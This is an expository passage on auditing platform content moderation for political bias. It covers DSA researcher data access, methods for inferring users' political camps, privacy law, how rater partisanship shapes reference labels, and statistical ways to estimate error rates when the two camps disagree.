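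Article 40 of the DSA is the only way an outsider might obtain removed posts. It lets researchers ask a platform directly for data that is already public, and lets "vetted" researchers request internal data through a national regulator. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a vetted researcher must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a request or explain a refusal, but can extend this deadline. A platform may propose changes to the request, but it cannot refuse for commercial reasons alone.

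The route for internal data opened on October 29, 2025. The European Commission reported that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026. One team applied for TikTok data as soon as the portal went live and described what happened in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The Irish regulator, which handles TikTok because the company's European base is in Ireland, rejected the application in February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the applicants were independent of commercial interests.

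In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any requests for internal data, according to notes on the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller also said that platforms' catalogues of available data were superficial, so applicants have to guess what data the companies keep. In October 2025, the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, which is covered by a separate part of Article 40.

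A successful applicant could in principle ask for the text of removed posts, along with scores and a sample of posts left up. That would cover everything the specification needs except each author's politics. The applicant need not live in the EU but must study risks there, so an audit of how a platform treats supporters of rival Polish or French parties would qualify much more easily than an audit of how it treats Republicans and Democrats.

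### How to infer an author's camp

Most people do not state their party in their profile, and those who do are probably more partisan. Researchers have developed several ways to guess an account's party.

**Accounts followed.** People tend to follow politicians they agree with. Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand developed a method that scores any user who follows at least one account on a list of political elites. Renault and colleagues, who include both of them, counted users with scores above zero as Republican and below zero as Democratic. Pablo Barberá's older method uses a statistical model to place each user on a scale, which in the same study ran from −2.5 (strongly liberal) to 2.5 (strongly conservative). Following earlier research, Renault and colleagues counted users above 1 as Republican and those at or below 1 as Democratic, so a user at 0.8 counted as a Democrat despite being somewhat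 to the right on the scale.

Both methods exclude people who follow no politicians. They also require data on whom each user follows, which some platforms hide, and lists of American politicians don't help classify users in other countries. Platforms can also remove evidence by banning politicians. When Twitter banned Trump in January 2021, researchers lost a clue to the politics of his tens of millions of followers.

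The *Nature* paper sorted users by whether they had posted a hashtag supporting Trump or one supporting Biden during the 2020 campaign. Posting a campaign hashtag is strong evidence of a user's politics, though people sometimes use the other side's hashtag to mock it. The method leaves out everyone who posted neither kind of hashtag. Users who post campaign hashtags are likely to post more, and more angrily, than others in their party, so the error rate for them may differ from the rate for their party as a whole.

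An auditor can also score a news outlet, channel or page by the politics of the people who follow or share it. These audience scores suit audits of publishers but are a weak guide to the politics of individuals, since a liberal may comment under a conservative's YouTube video. Outlets with mixed audiences score near the middle, and the auditor has to drop them or force them into a camp. Any errors in measuring the audience's politics also carry over to the score.

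Curated lists are the most accurate way to assign the accounts they cover. An auditor who studies members of Congress knows each member's party with near certainty, which is one reason that counts such as the Media Research Center's concentrate on politicians. But Congress has only 535 members, and platforms may treat prominent accounts differently from those of ordinary users. Lists of "left-wing" and "right-wing" media pages are less certain because they depend on their compilers' judgment.

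A language model can read a user's posts and guess the author's politics, even when the author follows no politicians. Renault and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, when the two methods based on accounts followed disagreed or one of them gave no result. The model read the user's 500 most recent tweets, and the researchers kept only users whom at least two of the three methods put in the same camp. A model has little evidence about users who never write about politics. It also cannot read posts that the platform has already removed, which may have been the most revealing.

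Accuracy figures for all these methods depend on whom the researchers tested. Raviv Cohen and Derek Ruths warned in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (2013) that published accuracies were nearly 30% higher than could be expected among ordinary users, because of how researchers had collected their test data. A method that sorts politicians and activists almost perfectly may do much worse with people who mostly post about football. Auditors are safest measuring accuracy on their own sample, either by asking some account holders which camp they support or by matching accounts to voter records in the American states that register voters by party.

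The method of assigning accounts to camps can change the result. Renault and colleagues studied Community Notes, the X programme in which users attach corrections to posts. Combining Mosleh and Rand's method with Barberá's, they found that 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones received notes that raters found helpful. The ratio was 1.7 with Mosleh and Rand's method alone and 2.1 with Barberá's alone. If the combined method classified everyone correctly, randomly assigning about 17% of the posts to the wrong camp would be enough to lower the ratio from 2.3 to 1.7. The three versions may also cover different users, which could explain part of the difference.

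A two-camp split leaves out independents, who make up more than four in ten American adults in Gallup's polls. Many lean towards a party, but an auditor who assigns all of them to one will be guessing in some cases. It is better to put independents in a separate group and report its error rates too. In countries with many parties, a single left-right scale may place a nationalist next to a free-market liberal, even if the dispute is about how the platform treats nationalists. A separate group for each party would avoid this, but the small parties would have very few posts.

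### Privacy and the law

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, treats political opinions as a "special category" of personal data, which no one may process without a specific exception. The exceptions include a person's explicit consent, information that the person has plainly made public, and scientific research under suitable safeguards. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. A list of accounts with inferred parties is therefore sensitive even if many of the guesses are wrong.

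The DSA also bans advertising based on profiling that uses such data. According to the *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) from the EDPB, the EU's board of privacy regulators, the ban applies even where the platform has a valid exception under the GDPR. The ban covers only advertising, so it would not stop an audit, but it gives platforms a reason not to keep political profiles. Without those profiles, a company cannot calculate error rates by camp. A regulator who wanted these rates would be asking the company to infer its users' politics, which privacy law is meant to discourage.

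*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers applying for platform data to show that they comply with the GDPR, which may mean writing a formal assessment of the risks to the people in the data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator can require researchers to work inside a secure system without taking any data away. An auditor could infer users' political camps inside that system, publish only the totals and then delete the list of accounts. Asking users for consent is legally simpler, but it limits the audit to volunteers, and people who distrust platforms and universities may be less willing to take part.

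### What wrong assignments do to the result

Suppose camps A and B have 100,000 accounts each, and the platform removes something from 3% of the accounts in A and 1% of those in B. The auditor puts 10% of each camp's accounts in the wrong camp, at random. The group labelled A then contains 90,000 accounts from A and 10,000 from B, so its observed removal rate is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 1% = 2.8%

and the rate for the group labelled B is

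0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2%

A threefold gap has shrunk to 2.3. Mistakes of this kind mix the groups and so make them look more alike:

| Accounts in the wrong camp | Observed rate, A | Observed rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |

Wrong camp assignments also make the two camps' false positive and false negative rates look more alike than they are. An auditor who finds no difference may therefore be auditing a fair platform or using a poor method of assigning camps. An auditor who knows the share of wrong assignments can easily calculate the true rates. If 10% of the accounts assigned to each camp belong to the other, and the measured rates are 2.8% for camp A and 1.2% for camp B, the true rate for camp A is (0.9 × 2.8% − 0.1 × 1.2%) / 0.8 = 3%.

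The gap shrinks more when one camp is much smaller. If A has 80,000 accounts and B has 20,000, the group labelled B contains 18,000 accounts from B and 8,000 from A. Its observed rate is 1.6%, against 2.9% for the group labelled A, so the threefold gap falls to a factor of 1.8.

All of this assumes that errors in assigning camps are unrelated to removal. If they are related, the auditor can find a gap where none exists. Suppose each camp has 100,000 accounts, the platform removes something from 2% of the accounts in each, and the auditor uses a language model to assign camps. The model misplaces 10% of accounts at random, except that it is more likely to assign accounts that use crude language to camp A. The moderation classifier is also more likely to flag crude language, so the model assigns 30% of camp B's sanctioned accounts to camp A. The group labelled A then has 1,800 sanctioned accounts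 from camp A and 600 from camp B, while the group labelled B has 1,400 from camp B and 200 from camp A. The observed rates are about 2.4% and 1.6%, so the platform appears to sanction accounts in camp A 50% more often than those in camp B.

Missing accounts can hide a gap in the same way. The true rates are again 3% for camp A and 1% for camp B, but the sanction is now suspension, which hides the list of accounts a user follows. If the auditor assigns camps only after the suspensions and has to discard half of the suspended accounts in camp A but none in camp B, the observed rate for A falls to about 1.5%.

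The auditor should save evidence of each account's politics before the platform acts, preferably evidence that the moderation classifier is unlikely to use, such as voter registration, rather than the wording of the posts. The auditor should then check the assignments against what users say about themselves, separately for accounts with and without removals. An overall accuracy of 90% could hide the pattern in the second-to-last example, where the model is right about 90% of ordinary accounts but only 70% of the sanctioned ones in camp B.

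## How political leaning changes what people label as a violation

An auditor who has the moderation decisions and the political camps still needs reference labels, and the people who supply them also have political leanings. Suppose a platform forbids false health claims that could cause harm, and a post says that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility. Three raters want to leave it up. One believes the claim. Another thinks it is false but reads the rule as covering only posts that urge people to refuse treatment. The third agrees that the post is false and breaks the rule, but thinks platforms should not remove posts for being wrong.

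Some of these raters disagree with the platform about the facts, some about what the rule means, and some about whether to remove the post. An auditor who asks only "Should this post come down?" gets the same answer from all of them and cannot tell why each one disagrees. Most research on raters' politics asks roughly this question.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers often report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that raters will sometimes agree by luck:

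α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat each label two batches of ten posts.

| | Both say violation | Both say compliant | Split | Simple agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 0.41 |
| Batch 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |

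In batch 1 the two raters disagreed on two of the ten posts, so observed disagreement is 0.2. They gave 20 labels, 4 of "violation" and 16 of "compliant". Two labels drawn at random from those 20 would differ with probability 2 × 4 × 16 / (20 × 19) = 0.337, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.337 = 0.41. The same two disagreements lower alpha less in batch 2, where the labels divide evenly and chance alone would produce more disagreement. Alphas from samples with very different shares of violations are therefore hard to compare. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa, for more, also correct for chance agreement.

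By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" agreement and values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate". Agreement on toxicity often falls below both ranges. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) calculated an alpha of 0.14 for crowd workers' toxicity labels on a public collection of comments. They then gave 50 comments to ten people with experience of subjective labelling. Alpha was 0.27 among the six with at least five years' experience and 0.40 among the four with one year.

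To measure the effect of politics, researchers have to compare raters by camp. A low alpha does not show that politics causes the disagreement, since people in the same camp also disagree.

### Who finds what offensive

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 American crowd workers to rate the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black, such as one asking why there is no white history month. Five were in African American English and inoffensive in content, and five contained swear words but no slurs, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. The researchers did not define "offensive" or "racist" for the raters, because they wanted readers' own reactions.

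More conservative raters tended to score the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). Political leaning therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation between raters in the racism scores. A scale of racist beliefs predicted both scores better, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.57. Conservatives found the swearing posts somewhat more offensive (0.17). They also tended to rate the posts in African American English as more racist, but that correlation was tiny (0.08) and just short of statistical significance.

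In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post. Conservatives again gave higher scores to African American English, and this time the difference was significant. On the anti-Black posts, racist beliefs still predicted lower scores, but political leaning was not a significant predictor. The large correlations in the first study may be partly due to its five hand-picked anti-Black posts.

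In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, raters further to the right were slightly more likely to call a post hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14, so conservatives are not simply more lenient raters. Ideology mattered more for the label "speculation" than for hate speech. Election posts contain many attacks on politicians and their voters, and raters may be quicker to see hatred when their own side is the target, though the correlation alone cannot show that.

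The largest dataset shows the same pattern. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed the judgments of 16,221 American crowd workers on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated how toxic a comment was from 0 to 4, then said whether it should stay up, whether it should be removed, or whether that "depends on the context". Agreement between raters was low (alpha = 0.14). The paper's main results concern gender, race and sexual orientation, but its supplement covers political affiliation, using a model that compares people who rated the same comment. Liberals and independents each had a log-odds coefficient of −0.284 relative to conservatives, which means their odds of wanting a comment removed were about 25% lower. If a conservative had a 33% chance of wanting a comment removed, an otherwise similar liberal would have a 27% chance.

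Liberals also rated the comments about 0.2 points less toxic. Once the model accounts for how toxic each person found the comment, the political coefficients are close to zero. Conservatives wanted more comments removed because they saw more toxicity in them, but they were no more likely than liberals to want a comment removed when they found it equally toxic. The raters were volunteers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and do not represent the country.

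Chen and Lee then simulated how such differences affect moderation. They drew a team of 20 raters with a chosen demographic mix, picked one team member at random for each comment the team had rated, and used that person's recorded answer to decide whether the comment stayed. They then used each group's own ratings to calculate how much moderation had reduced the toxicity that group perceived. They repeated this 2,000 times for each mix. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity as women perceived it fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did better than others only when they made up more than about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population.

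The simulation did not vary the team's politics. The coefficients suggest that a mostly conservative team would remove more of these comments than a mostly liberal one, though Sap and colleagues' results suggest that it might remove fewer of the anti-Black ones. The result for small minorities may also apply to small parties. If a small party's supporters judge posts differently from everyone else, a panel that mirrors the population will usually outvote them.

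### Politics against sexual orientation

In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ news stories from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. One Republican, one Democrat and one independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ people, or as irrelevant.

| Pair of raters | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Democrat and independent | 0.477 |
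| LGBTQ and non-LGBTQ | 0.449 |
| Democrat and Republican | 0.408 |
| Republican and independent | 0.396 |

Pofcher and colleagues conclude that political leaning affected disagreement more than sexual orientation did, even on this subject. The direction is plausible, but the gaps are small and the design cannot fully separate the two influences. Each comment had one rater from each political group, so any LGBTQ and non-LGBTQ raters who labelled the same comment also differed in politics. No two Republicans or two Democrats labelled the same comment, so the study cannot show how often people in the same camp would have disagreed. Agreement was highest between Democrats and independents, at 0.477, which still leaves plenty of disagreement that has little to do with being a Republican.

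Some disagreements seem to come from raters interpreting the label differently. One comment mocked the brewer Anheuser-Busch as "Transheuser-Busch" and said the company deserved its treatment. The Republican rater marked the comment positive, and the other two raters marked it negative. The Republican may have approved of the comment or thought "positive" described its cheerful tone.

These differences carried over to language models. Pofcher and colleagues trained one model on each group's labels and ran all three on 150,000 new comments. Agreement was higher between the Democratic and independent models (0.67) than between either of them and the Republican model (0.57). A classifier trained mainly on one camp's labels will tend to repeat that camp's judgments, and an audit that takes its reference labels from the same camp will count those judgments as correct.

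### Crowd workers applying a definition

Raters in most of these studies gave their own reactions, but moderators have to apply a rule. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) tested how well crowd workers do this. They told workers that a website was banning all political content and asked them to find the political posts. The posts came from accounts that Twitter had linked to Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign. In half of the experiment they asked only "Is this political?", and in the other half they gave workers Twitter's written policy on political content. Two of the researchers labelled the posts beforehand to provide the correct answers. The analysis covers 468 workers, although the exclusions listed in the paper would leave fewer.

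Without the policy, 81% of the posts that Republicans marked as political were political, against 72% for Democrats. With it, the figures were 79% and 78%. A worker's party did not significantly predict whether an answer was correct. The kind of post mattered more than the worker's party. Workers correctly sorted 83% of posts from accounts aimed at conservatives but only 69% of posts from accounts aimed at liberals, and the written policy narrowed that gap from 14 points to 11. Moderators with no partisan lean could therefore make more mistakes on one camp's posts if the signs of a political post are harder to spot on that side.

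The researchers then combined the answers of teams of two or three workers, counting a post as political if any member said so. Politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of a correct answer compared with single-party teams. Precision was about 95% for teams of only Democrats and Republicans, and 83% to 87% for teams that also included someone from neither party. But teams overall found only 35% to 41% of the political posts, while individual workers found about 68%.

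That drop is hard to explain. A team that marks a post whenever any member does should catch at least as many political posts as any member does alone. A rule requiring everyone to agree would more typically produce high precision with low recall. Mixed teams may also have benefited from being larger, because a team of three is more likely to be mixed than a team of two, and the statistical model did not adjust for team size. A gain from mixed panels is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence that it is as large as a doubling.

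### Which falsehoods people would remove

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 Americans to act as content moderators. Each participant judged 16 invented cases, four on each of four topics. The researchers randomly varied the author's party and number of followers, the harm that followed, and whether it was a repeat offense. Participants chose to remove the posts in 58% of cases about climate change denial, 66% for anti-vaccination claims, 69% for election denial and 71% for Holocaust denial.

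Democrats mostly chose removal on every topic. Republicans were almost evenly split on three topics and mostly chose not to remove climate change denial. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which a majority of them favoured removal. The party of the post's author had little effect on either group's choices.

Part of the partisan gap comes from disagreement about facts. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to reject the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Trump (84% versus 32%), and people who reject a claim are more willing to remove posts that make it. But when Kozyreva and colleagues looked only at respondents with accurate beliefs, Republicans were still less willing than Democrats to act. Even on Holocaust denial, where the parties barely differed on the facts and only about 5% of respondents rejected the established history, Democrats favoured removal more.

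In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines each, one attacking the other party's politicians and one attacking their own party's. They told participants that fact-checkers had found both headlines false, to try to remove any dispute about the facts.

| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
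|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Despite the warning, respondents rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate, more often when the headline suited their party. Appel and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who agreed that a headline was false, and Democrats were still almost twice as likely to want it removed. The researchers call this difference a preference gap. Favouritism had a smaller effect, and only among Democrats, who would remove 75% of the headlines that hurt their party and 64% of those that helped it. Republicans would remove 34% of each.

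### How partisans can agree and disagree at once

By contrast, *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) seems to find broad agreement between the parties. In December 2023 the researchers asked 3,357 Americans how they would handle a series of offensive posts if they ran a platform. They varied the group attacked (Black people, Jews, Palestinians or white people), the severity of the language, from criticism to incitement, and the post author's party and position. Both parties were more willing to remove posts attacking Black people and Jews than posts attacking white people, and both became stricter as the language worsened. The one clear exception was that Democrats, but not Republicans, prioritized moderating attacks on Palestinians over attacks on white people. The post author's party made no difference.

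Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on white people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on white people and on Jews.

The parties agree on the order in which posts deserve removal, but Solomon and colleagues also found that they differ on how many to remove. Democrats were mostly 10 to 20 percentage points more willing to act, and almost 25 points more willing to remove dehumanising posts. Appel and colleagues measured support for removing false headlines and did not ask whether the parties would rank those headlines alike. Both findings can be true if the parties rank posts similarly by severity but set different thresholds for removal.

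Suppose there are 20 posts at each of five levels of severity. Republicans count levels 4 and 5 as violations, and Democrats count levels 3, 4 and 5. The two groups rank the posts by severity in the same way and agree on 80 of the 100 labels.

| Platform removes | Errors by Republican labels | Errors by Democratic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 3 to 5 | 20 false removals | None |
| Levels 4 and 5 | None | 20 missed violations |

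Republicans complain of censorship under the stricter policy and Democrats complain of neglect under the looser one, while the other party is satisfied in each case. This resembles the actual dispute in the United States, and different thresholds for a violation are enough to produce it, without hostility towards either party's posts. Real raters do not have such sharp cut-offs, and Solomon and colleagues found that severity affected Democrats' judgments more than Republicans'.

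Chen and Lee's results fit less well with the survey results, since conservatives in their data wanted more comments removed and showed no extra reluctance once perceived toxicity was equal. This may be because their raters read actual comments, many of them presumably crude, whereas the survey respondents read short descriptions or headlines that the researchers had already identified as false or hateful. People who want a comment removed may also rate it as more toxic, in which case adjusting for toxicity would hide a difference in preference.

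### What clearer instructions can reduce

Clearer instructions reduce disagreement most when raters differ over what the rule means. The two researchers who labelled posts for Thebault-Spieker and colleagues agreed on 76% of the first batch, met to resolve their differences, and agreed on 91% of the next. Much disagreement over hate speech is about definitions. In HateXplain, a dataset whose raters separate hate speech from merely offensive posts, raters disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). In 43% of the disputed posts in a smaller test set, they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Specifying whether a slur without a threat counts as hate speech, for example, would settle some of those cases.

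Even raters who know a definition can disagree about how to apply it, however. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached an alpha of only 0.38. Narrower questions help practised raters more than novices. Alpha for "threat" was about 0.6 in both of Dutta and colleagues' experienced groups, well above their figures for "toxicity", but only 0.12 among the crowd workers. Party can also affect answers to some questions but not others. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) used raters of different parties to label comments about COVID-19 vaccines. Party influenced how raters classified a comment's subject but had no significant effect on whether they thought it described a vaccinated person or expressed regret.

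Instructions do much less to reduce disagreement over facts. Appel and colleagues told respondents outright that the headlines were false, and respondents still rated a fifth of them as accurate. A rulebook can avoid the problem by telling raters to treat a claim as false whenever a named authority says it is. Raters can then apply the rule consistently whatever they believe, but the camps may then argue about the authority.

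Rewording the question won't persuade a rater who opposes removing falsehoods to support it, but the auditor can ask "Does this post break the rule as written?" and record the rater's view on removal separately. A rater who dislikes the rule may still read it narrowly, so that preference will probably still affect the answer to some extent. None of these studies asked the same people both questions about the same posts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

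## Estimating error rates without an agreed truth

People's politics affect which posts they call violations, so an audit's error rates depend on whose labels it uses. The same removals can therefore look biased against either camp.

### One set of removals, two panels

Suppose an auditor samples 10,000 posts from each camp and finds that the system removed 130 of camp A's and 300 of camp B's. Two panels, one of camp A's supporters and one of camp B's, then label all 20,000 posts.

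| | Camp A's posts | Camp B's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 130 | 300 |
| Removed posts that A's panel calls violations | 70 | 250 |
| All posts that A's panel calls violations | 90 | 310 |
| Removed posts that B's panel calls violations | 110 | 150 |
| All posts that B's panel calls violations | 140 | 180 |

According to A's panel, the system wrongly removed 60 of camp A's 9,910 compliant posts and 50 of camp B's 9,690, so the false positive rates are 0.61% and 0.52%. According to B's panel, it wrongly removed 20 of camp A's 9,860 compliant posts and 150 of camp B's 9,820, or 0.20% and 1.53%. The false positive rate is therefore slightly higher for camp A under the first panel's labels, but more than seven times as high for camp B under the second's.

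The false negative rates barely change. They are 22% for camp A and 19% for camp B by the first set of labels, and 21% and 17% by the second. The panels disagree mainly about posts that the system removed, and those posts affect the false positive rates much more.

### Ways to build reference labels

Many auditors would have a few experts label the posts by applying the platform's written rule, without seeing who posted or what the system decided. Experts can learn a long rulebook, and hiding the author stops them from favouring a politician they like. But the text of a political post often reveals the author's side. Some rules also depend on who the author is. For example, a platform may let members of a group use a slur about themselves, and an expert who cannot see the author may label those posts as violations.

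Experts disagree with one another too. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a test in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed 59.3% of the time. An auditor with a small budget may have only one expert label each post, which hides this disagreement. In the crowd-worker experiment by Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, the two researchers who set the correct answers both labelled the same fifth of the posts and divided the rest between them, so the correct answer for the other 80% was one person's judgment.

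An audit that uses experts may still be credible on the right. According to *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Republicans rated expert panels as more legitimate than panels of laypeople, though they rated expert panels lower than Democrats and independents did.

**Politically balanced panels.** A panel with equal numbers from each camp is harder to accuse of bias. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which a small balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. But a majority vote on a balanced panel favours whichever camp is more united. Suppose five supporters of each camp judge two equally nasty posts, one attacking each camp. All five of camp A's supporters and one of camp B's object to the post attacking camp A, so the panel calls it a violation by six votes to four. Only three of camp B's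 supporters and one of camp A's object to the post attacking camp B, so it gets four votes and counts as compliant.

Majority voting may also add little accuracy. In the experiment by Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, when workers had no written policy, 75% of the posts that majorities marked as political were political, compared with 73% for individual workers. When workers had a written policy, the figures were 73% for majorities and 79% for individuals.

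**Separate results for each panel.** The auditor can instead publish what each camp's panel found, as in the example above. No camp is outvoted, and readers can see whether the conclusion depends on whom they trust. But the audit may end without an answer. Panellists who know how the auditor will use their labels also have a reason to judge their own side's posts leniently, and people who volunteer for such panels may be more partisan than the camp they represent.

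Estimating error rates from **only the posts on which both panels agree** requires a count of how the two sets of labels overlap. The counts below are one possibility that fits the totals in the example.

| | Both panels say violation | Only A's panel does | Only B's panel does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A, removed | 65 | 5 | 45 | 15 |
| Camp A, left up | 15 | 5 | 15 | 9,835 |
| Camp B, removed | 140 | 110 | 10 | 40 |
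| Camp B, left up | 25 | 35 | 5 | 9,635 |

If the auditor drops every disputed post, the false positive rates are 15 / 9,850 = 0.15% for camp A and 40 / 9,675 = 0.41% for camp B. Both camps would accept the labels on the remaining posts, but the auditor has thrown out about 40% of the removals. The posts that are left are mostly easy cases, so the rates make the system look better than either panel thinks it is.

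**Agreement across political lines.** The auditor can keep the disputed posts and call a post a violation only if both panels do. Every disputed removal then counts as a mistake, and the rates rise to 65 / 9,920 = 0.66% and 160 / 9,835 = 1.63%. This standard suits people who think a platform should remove only what both sides condemn, but not those who complain about missed violations, because a threat or slur that only one camp recognises counts as compliant and is left out of the false negative rate.

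| Reference label | Camp A | Camp B | A's rate ÷ B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's panel | 0.61% | 0.52% | 1.17 |
| B's panel | 0.20% | 1.53% | 0.13 |
| Agreed posts only | 0.15% | 0.41% | 0.37 |
| Violation only if both panels say so | 0.66% | 1.63% | 0.40 |

A statistical model can estimate how reliable each rater is and weight the votes accordingly. The classic version, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, gives every rater two error rates. It starts from the majority view of each post and calculates how often each rater disagrees with it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each post is a violation, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

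Suppose 10% of the posts in a batch are violations. Ann catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant posts, while Ben catches 60% and wrongly flags 20%. If Ann flags a post and Ben does not, the odds that it is a violation are

(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.80) = 1

which is a probability of 50%. If only Ben flags it, the odds are

(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.60 / 0.20) × (0.10 / 0.95) = 0.035

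or a probability of about 3%.

The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but members of the same political camp often make the same mistakes. On a panel of seven Democrats and three Republicans, the model starts from majority votes that mostly reflect the Democrats' judgments, so it may well estimate high error rates for the Republicans. Equal numbers help, but the votes alone can't show whether a camp that votes together is right or wrong.

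Community Notes, X's programme of user-written corrections, handles this by estimating each rater's viewpoint. Raters mark a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, set out the formula that predicts each rating:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

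The software estimates these values from the ratings, without knowing anyone's party. In an example with a baseline of 0.2, two raters have average leniency (0) and viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. A note with helpfulness 0.5 and viewpoint 0 has a predicted rating of 0.7 from both. A note with helpfulness 0.2 and viewpoint 0.8 has a predicted rating of 0.8 from the first rater and 0 from the second. X displays notes with high helpfulness values, so it would favour the first note even though one side prefers the second. People call this a bridging algorithm.

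In the United States the estimated viewpoints follow party lines closely. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. An auditor could ask raters "Does this post break the rule?" and use the same model to label posts from their answers.

The designer of such a model must still make choices that affect the labels. X's version penalises large helpfulness and leniency values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so a note gets a high helpfulness value only when viewpoint cannot explain its ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the factor of five arbitrary and point out that changing it alters how many notes appear to have broad agreement.

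X's model also allows for only one kind of political disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 213 million ratings with a second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, which could explain part of the gap.

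### Reporting a range, and the bias that would cancel a finding

An auditor with two sets of labels should publish both results, each with its sampling error, rather than an average, which would describe neither panel's view. The model specification's margin for the ratio of the two false positive rates is 0.8 to 1.25. With the labels of A's panel, the ratio is 1.17 (95% confidence interval about 0.81 to 1.71), so the result is undecided. With the labels of B's panel, the ratio is 0.13 (0.08 to 0.21), so the result is unequal. The overall verdict should be "undecided", with both results beside it.

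The auditor can get a wider range by settling every disputed post in the direction that lowers the rate, and then in the direction that raises it. Camp A's false positive rate then lies between 0.15% and 0.66%, and camp B's between 0.41% and 1.63%. The ranges overlap, so camp A's rate could be higher than camp B's, but only if more than half of the disputed removals in camp A were mistaken and no more than a fifth of those in camp B were.

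The other useful figure is how wrong the labels would have to be for the gap to disappear. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out the arithmetic for criminal justice, where auditors test whether a program predicts reoffending fairly but have records only of who was arrested again. Applied to moderation, let F be the number of removed posts that the labels call compliant, N the number of all posts that they call compliant, and h the number of those N posts that are really violations. Then

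(F − h) / (N − h) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ F / (N − h)

The rate is at the lower limit if the system removed all the hidden violations and at the upper limit if it removed none. When B's panel judges camp B, F is 150 and N is 9,820. If the panel wrongly cleared 100 violations by its own side, the true rate is between 0.51% and 1.54%.

If camp A's labels contain no mistakes, about 130 of the 150 supposedly wrongful removals would have to be real violations to bring camp B's rate down to the 0.20% that the same panel found for camp A. The finding of A's panel is much weaker, since it disappears if only 9 of the 60 removals that the panel considered wrongful were correct. An auditor can report the first finding this way: "This result holds unless the panel misjudged at least 130 of 150 removals in camp B's favour."

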